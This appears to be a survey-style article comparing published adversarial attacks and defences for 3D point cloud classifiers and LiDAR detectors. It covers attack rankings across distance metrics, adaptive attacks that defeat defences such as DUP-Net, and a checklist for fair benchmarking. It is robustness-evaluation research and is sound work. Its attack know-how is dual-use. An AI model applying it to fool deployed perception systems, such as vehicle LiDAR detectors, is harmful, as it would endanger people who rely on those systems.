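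The attacks differ in distance, but their ranking depends on which distance is measured. GeoA3 has a much smaller Hausdorff distance than SI-Adv, as expected, because it penalises this distance directly. SI-Adv has smaller Chamfer and L2 distances and is about 100 times as fast. At these speeds, altering 10,000 objects one after another would take GeoA3 11 days and SI-Adv less than three hours.

This trade-off depends on the victim model. On DGCNN, GeoA3 also has the smaller Chamfer distance, 10.60 against 14.91, as it does on the other two victims, PCT and CurveNet. The same pattern appears on ScanObjectNN.

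SubAttack has the smallest Chamfer and L2 distances in all eight combinations of victim and dataset. For Hausdorff distance, SubAttack has the smallest in four combinations and GeoA3 in the other four. SubAttack has an advantage because it chooses which points to move using a score that includes all three distances. But this can explain only a small part of its lead, because WAAttack doesn't use the score and its distances are almost as small.

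Tuning could matter more, because Chen and colleagues chose WAAttack's step-size settings through tests on DGCNN, one of the victim models, and describe no similar search for the older attacks. Their version of 3DAdv has an average L2 distance of 0.77, while Xiang and colleagues reported 0.30 for the original, which had the harder task of making the model predict a chosen class. Scaling explains some of the gap, because Chen and colleagues fit objects into a cube and Xiang and colleagues fit them into a ball. But switching from a unit ball to a cube from −1 to 1 with the same centre enlarges an object by a factor of at most √3, which would raise 0.30 only to 0.52. 3DAdv could therefore probably do better than the table suggests.

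SubAttack's own Chamfer distance on DGCNN also varies, from 2.89 in the main comparison to 2.10 in a separate test with the same number of subsets, presumably because some other setting differed. A gap as small as the one between SI-Adv (3.72) and CIM (3.81) is therefore little evidence that either attack is better. WAAttack and SubAttack lead by much more, which is good evidence that they beat the older attacks as Chen and colleagues ran them, but weaker evidence that they would beat well-tuned versions.

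### Attacks that have to transfer

In their 2023 paper *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, Ji, Wang and colleagues computed eleven attacks on a surrogate PointNet and tried the results on eight classifiers, including a PointNet trained with different settings. They did this because, like Tao and colleagues, they consider white-box tests unrealistic. Attacks that shift points could change each coordinate by up to 0.16, one attack added 100 points, and another deleted 200 of the 1,024.

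Ji and colleagues call this setting black-box. They write in their introduction that the attacker doesn't know the model's structure or training data, but their detailed rules allow the attacker to know both. The setting is closer to grey-box under the NIST definitions.

Averaged over all classifiers, with and without defences, projected gradient descent had the highest success rate, at 51.8%, followed by SI-Adv at 36.2%, GeoA3 at 18.8% and 3DAdv at 12.5%. These rates appear to count every misclassified object. The same classifiers and defences misclassify about 12.3% of unaltered objects, so 3DAdv had almost no effect here, although it succeeded every time in the white-box test by Chen and colleagues.

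The comparison is uneven even though the attacks share a limit of 0.16, because a minimum-distance attack such as 3DAdv may use little of it, while projected gradient descent can use all of it. Ji and colleagues observe that the attacks whose changes are least visible tend to transfer poorly.

The order also depends on the defence. The table shows PointNet's accuracy under five of the attacks, so the lowest figure in each column belongs to the strongest attack:

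| Attack | No defence | Outlier filter | Hybrid training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 34.3% | 42.1% | 80.2% |
| SI-Adv | 31.4% | 63.2% | 53.1% |
| L3A | 45.4% | 63.7% | 50.3% |
| Attack of Tsai and colleagues | 45.1% | 80.1% | 64.7% |
| Deletion of 200 points | 59.6% | 57.9% | 77.6% |

Each column has a different strongest attack, even though the objects, surrogate and type of victim are the same. Deletion does relatively well against the filter, which can't restore missing points. In hybrid training, the network learns from clouds altered by adding points, by deleting points and by projected gradient descent. This protects it well against projected gradient descent, but less well against L3A, which is designed to avoid poor local optima.

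Part of the published table may contain a copying error. For four of the eight classifiers, hybrid training and another defence, IF-Defense, have identical accuracies to two decimal places under two of the attacks. The accuracies for projected gradient descent with hybrid training also look odd, at 77% to 81% for four classifiers and 39% to 54% for the other four. If the second group's accuracies were similar to the first's, the attack's average success rate would fall to about 48%, still the highest.

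### Attacks that account for the defence

In 2019, Liu and colleagues concluded that point cloud classifiers are easier to defend than image classifiers, because simple defences worked against their white-box attacks. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) tested two more elaborate defences with attacks designed to defeat them.

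One of these defences was DUP-Net, which removes outliers and uses a network called PU-Net to fill in new points before PointNet classifies the result. The attacker can compute gradients through PU-Net and PointNet, and Sun and colleagues dealt with the outlier filter much as JGBA does. They computed targeted attacks on one, two or all three parts of the system and measured accuracy:

| Parts included in the search | PointNet alone | PU-Net and PointNet | Full DUP-Net | L2 distance |
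|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.3% | 87.5% | 86.3% | 0 |
| PointNet | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| PU-Net and PointNet | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| Filter, PU-Net and PointNet | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.62 |

DUP-Net looked almost perfect against the attack that ignored the defence, but the adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to zero. The adaptive attack needed about twice the L2 distance, so DUP-Net makes an attack more visible but does not prevent it.

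The other defence, GvG-PointNet++, learns to predict the object's centre from each local group of points. If a group's prediction is too far off, the network ignores that group. An attacker can fool the classifier while keeping the predictions accurate, so that the network still uses the altered groups. An attacker can also spoil the predictions, so that the network discards too many groups to recognise the object.

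When each coordinate could change by at most 0.05, an attack that spoiled the predictions reduced accuracy to zero, while one that ignored the defence reduced it to 5.4%. The abstract reports 100% success against both defences, but when Sun and colleagues limited the L2 distance instead, GvG-PointNet++ kept at least 2.1% accuracy, even with the largest budget.

They also tested PointNets that they had trained on adversarial examples, a defence called adversarial training. The pooling layer determined whether a one-step gradient attack (white-box) was stronger than an evolutionary attack with 2,000 queries (black-box). With max pooling, the gradient attack was weaker, leaving 72.8% accuracy compared with 53.4% for the evolutionary attack. With sum pooling, which adds up the points' features instead of taking the largest, the gradient attack was stronger, leaving 44.4% compared with 52.7%.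 Repeated gradient steps lowered accuracy more than either attack on both networks, so one-step attacks are a poor test of what an attacker with full knowledge of the network can do.

### Defence papers from 2026

Papers that propose defences often contain large tables of attacks. *APC* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests eleven white-box attacks against eight defences. One of these is APC itself, a small network that moves each point to cancel the attack. *PWAVEP* tests five attacks against six defences, including its own, which deletes the most suspicious 1% of points and smooths the next 9%.

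In the first of these tables, deleting points is the weakest of the eleven attacks on an undefended PointNet, which still classifies 36.1% of objects correctly. But it is the strongest attack against IF-Defense, which rebuilds the object's surface, and against APC. HiT-ADV is the strongest against the outlier filter. Under HiT-ADV, accuracy is 16.7% with that filter and 83.6% with IF-Defense.

The ranking of Chen and colleagues' attacks also changes when the victim model has a defence. On DGCNN, SubAttack ranks first of the ten attacks against the outlier filter and ninth against DUP-Net, and the reverse is true of WAAttack.

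Three of the papers cover the same combination of ModelNet40, DGCNN and an outlier filter. The table gives the success rate from Chen and colleagues and the share of misclassified objects from the other two papers:

| Attack | Chen and colleagues | *PWAVEP* | Jung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoA3 | 97.4% | 41.3% | 27.1% |
| SI-Adv | 96.4% | 38.2% | 25.1% |
| HiT-ADV | 94.3% | 35.4% | 52.8% |

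HiT-ADV is the weakest of the three attacks in two papers and the strongest in the third. The rates differ by up to 70 percentage points between papers, possibly because Chen and colleagues included the filter in the search, while the others applied it afterwards. Their description is unclear on this point, and the budgets and filter settings may also differ. Each paper uses one protocol for all its attacks, but the protocols differ between papers.

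Neither defence paper's main comparison includes an attack that takes the new defence into account. *PWAVEP* defines the problem as one in which the attacker fools the classifier and purification is applied afterwards. Jung and colleagues list DUP-Net with an average accuracy of 72.3% on PointNet, although the adaptive attack had reduced its accuracy to zero six years earlier. APC's average of 84.7% could also fall sharply under an adaptive attack, because APC is an ordinary network through which an attacker can compute gradients.

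The averages also depend on which attacks they include. Over all eleven attacks on PointNet, IF-Defense averages 80.6% and hybrid training 80.1%. Without HiT-ADV, hybrid training leads, 81.9% to 80.3%. *Beyond Defenses* makes networks more stable by adding information about local curvature and changing the training loss. It reports an average gain of 20.02 percentage points on ModelNet40, which also depends on the choice of attacks.

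### Comparisons on LiDAR data

If an attack fools a detector, the detector may be fragile or the attack may be unusually strong. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025), in *Hi-ALPS*, try to separate these explanations with a fixed scale of simple changes that need no gradients. They apply the changes to the points inside each predicted box:

| Level | Change |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Shift random points in random directions |
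| 2 | Shift random points towards the centre of the box |
| 3 | Shift the outermost points towards the centre |
| 4 | Add or delete random points |
| 5 | Add or delete points in the outer part of the object |
| 6 | Run an optimised attack (planned but not tested) |

The tests covered six detectors on KITTI: Part-A², PointPillars, PointRCNN, PV-RCNN, SECOND and VoxSeT. Without any changes, their mean average precision ranged from 66.7% for PointPillars to 74.0% for Part-A². Level 1 had little effect. When half of each object's points changed, average precision fell to about 75% of its original value at level 2 and to less than half at level 5. These simple changes can therefore do serious damage, although an attacker would have to control a large share of the points.

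The levels don't form a consistent scale of difficulty. At level 1, a point can move by at most 1% of the box's diagonal, or about 5 centimetres for a typical car. At levels 2 and 3, it can move all the way to the centre. The larger effect at level 2 may therefore come from the distance the points move rather than the direction.

The ranking of the levels by damage also changes with the number of altered points. With half the points altered, every detector did worse at each higher level. With a quarter altered, PointRCNN, PointPillars and VoxSeT did better at level 5 than at level 4. For PointRCNN and VoxSeT, this means that adding random points (level 4) did more damage than deleting outer ones (level 5) when a quarter of the points were altered, but less when half were.

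Results can also vary because of differences in the attack's code. Published attacks often work only with one detector's software, so researchers have to rewrite them for each new victim. LiDAR-SHIELD, the testing program by Gkillas and colleagues, implements each attack once and runs the same code against every victim. They apply it to SECOND and PointPillars on KITTI and on 3,000 simulated frames, and to three segmentation networks on two sets of real scans.

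Even with shared code, attacks can run under different conditions. Users who connect a model to LiDAR-SHIELD also supply the loss from which white-box attacks compute gradients, and an unsuitable loss could make a fragile model look robust. The detection attacks also have budgets in different units. One limits how far each point moves, another deletes points, and a third adds points under a limit on the Chamfer distance. To compare these attacks at equal budgets, someone has to decide how many deleted points are equivalent to a movement of 10 centimetres.

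### When success curves cross

A success curve plots S(ε), the share of objects on which an attack succeeds with a change of at most ε, against the budget ε. For a given victim and distance metric, one attack is better than another if its curve is at least as high at every budget. If the curves cross, one attack is better for small budgets and the other for large ones.

An average distance can hide this. Suppose attack A needs a change of 0.1 on half the objects and 0.5 on the rest, while attack B always needs 0.3. Both succeed on every object and both have an average distance of 0.3. Their success rates at fixed budgets are very different:

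| Budget | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 100% |

If an attack eventually succeeds on every object, its average distance equals the area above its success curve:

average distance = ∫ (1 − S(ε)) dε, from zero to infinity

Curves of different shapes can have the same area above them, so summarizing a curve as a single score requires choosing how much weight to give each budget. Giving more weight to budgets around 0.2 favours A, and giving more to budgets around 0.4 favours B. The choice depends on how large a change the attacker can make without being noticed or stopped, not on the data.

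The LiDAR results above are a real example, since the ranking of adding and deleting points reverses between budgets of 25% and 50%. The ranking of the two attacks on GvG-PointNet++ also changes with the L2 budget. As the budget grows, the attack that keeps the predictions accurate leaves 7.5%, 4.4% and 2.1% accuracy, while the one that spoils them leaves 8.5%, 4.1% and 2.7%. But the gaps between these two attacks are at most one percentage point, so repeated runs might not show the same changes in ranking.

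The ranking of attacks can also depend on the distance metric. Each metric produces its own curve, and an attack can lead on one and trail on another, as GeoA3 and SI-Adv do on PointNet. Some pairs still have a clear order. In all eight combinations that Chen and colleagues tested, SubAttack has smaller average distances than SI-Adv on all three metrics and at least as high a success rate. Many other pairs have no clear order, so the attacks can only be partially ranked.

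### What a fair comparison needs

Each item in the table below can change the order of two attacks or the apparent size of the gap between them:

| Item | What to fix or report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Several architectures | GeoA3 and SI-Adv swap places on Chamfer distance between PointNet and DGCNN |
| Clean accuracy | A figure for every victim with every defence | DGCNN with DUP-Net classifies only 54.2% of clean objects correctly, according to Jung and colleagues |
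| Goal | One goal and one rule for counting successes | A chosen class is harder to reach than any wrong class |
| Knowledge | The models whose gradients the attacker can use | 3DAdv always works on a known PointNet but hardly ever transfers |
| Queries | Success at several query limits | An attack may need more queries than the victim allows |
| Points per cloud | The same number for all attacks | Doubling the points raises L2 by a factor of √2 if every point moves equally far |
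| Scaling | The same size and centre for all objects | A unit cube and a unit ball give different distances |
| Distance metric | The exact formula, tested on an unaltered cloud | The Hausdorff formula printed by Ji and colleagues doesn't give zero for an unaltered cloud |
| Budget | Success curves instead of a single rate | The order can change as the budget grows |
| Defence | Results with an adaptive attack | DUP-Net's accuracy falls from 84.5% to zero |
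| Computing time | Seconds on the same hardware, with training listed separately | GeoA3 takes about 100 times as long as SI-Adv |
| Tuning | The same effort for every attack, on objects kept out of the final test | 3DAdv's L2 distance differs widely between papers |

Researchers can compare how practical attacks are by giving each one the same number of seconds, but to measure a model's robustness, they should let each attack run until more steps stop helping. Sun and colleagues found that 200 gradient steps were usually enough for their adversarially trained PointNets. With median pooling, which takes the middle value of each feature, accuracy was still falling after 1,000 steps, so a shorter test would have overestimated that network's robustness.

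Tuning is the hardest item to check from a finished paper. The original code for the defence Ada3Diff, for example, wasn't available, so *PWAVEP* reimplemented it. On DGCNN under SI-Adv, the reimplementation achieved 75.7% accuracy on ModelNet40, slightly above PWAVEP's 74.5%, but only 55.6% on ShapeNet, against PWAVEP's 95.5%. Readers can't tell how much of that drop comes from Ada3Diff itself and how much from the new code or its settings.

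It also matters who runs the comparison. Researchers who propose an attack have a reason to tune it more carefully than its rivals. Those who propose a defence have no favourite attack, so they may rank attacks more neutrally, but they have little reason to look for an attack that breaks their defence. Having each attack's inventors tune it before a final test on unseen objects would reduce both problems.
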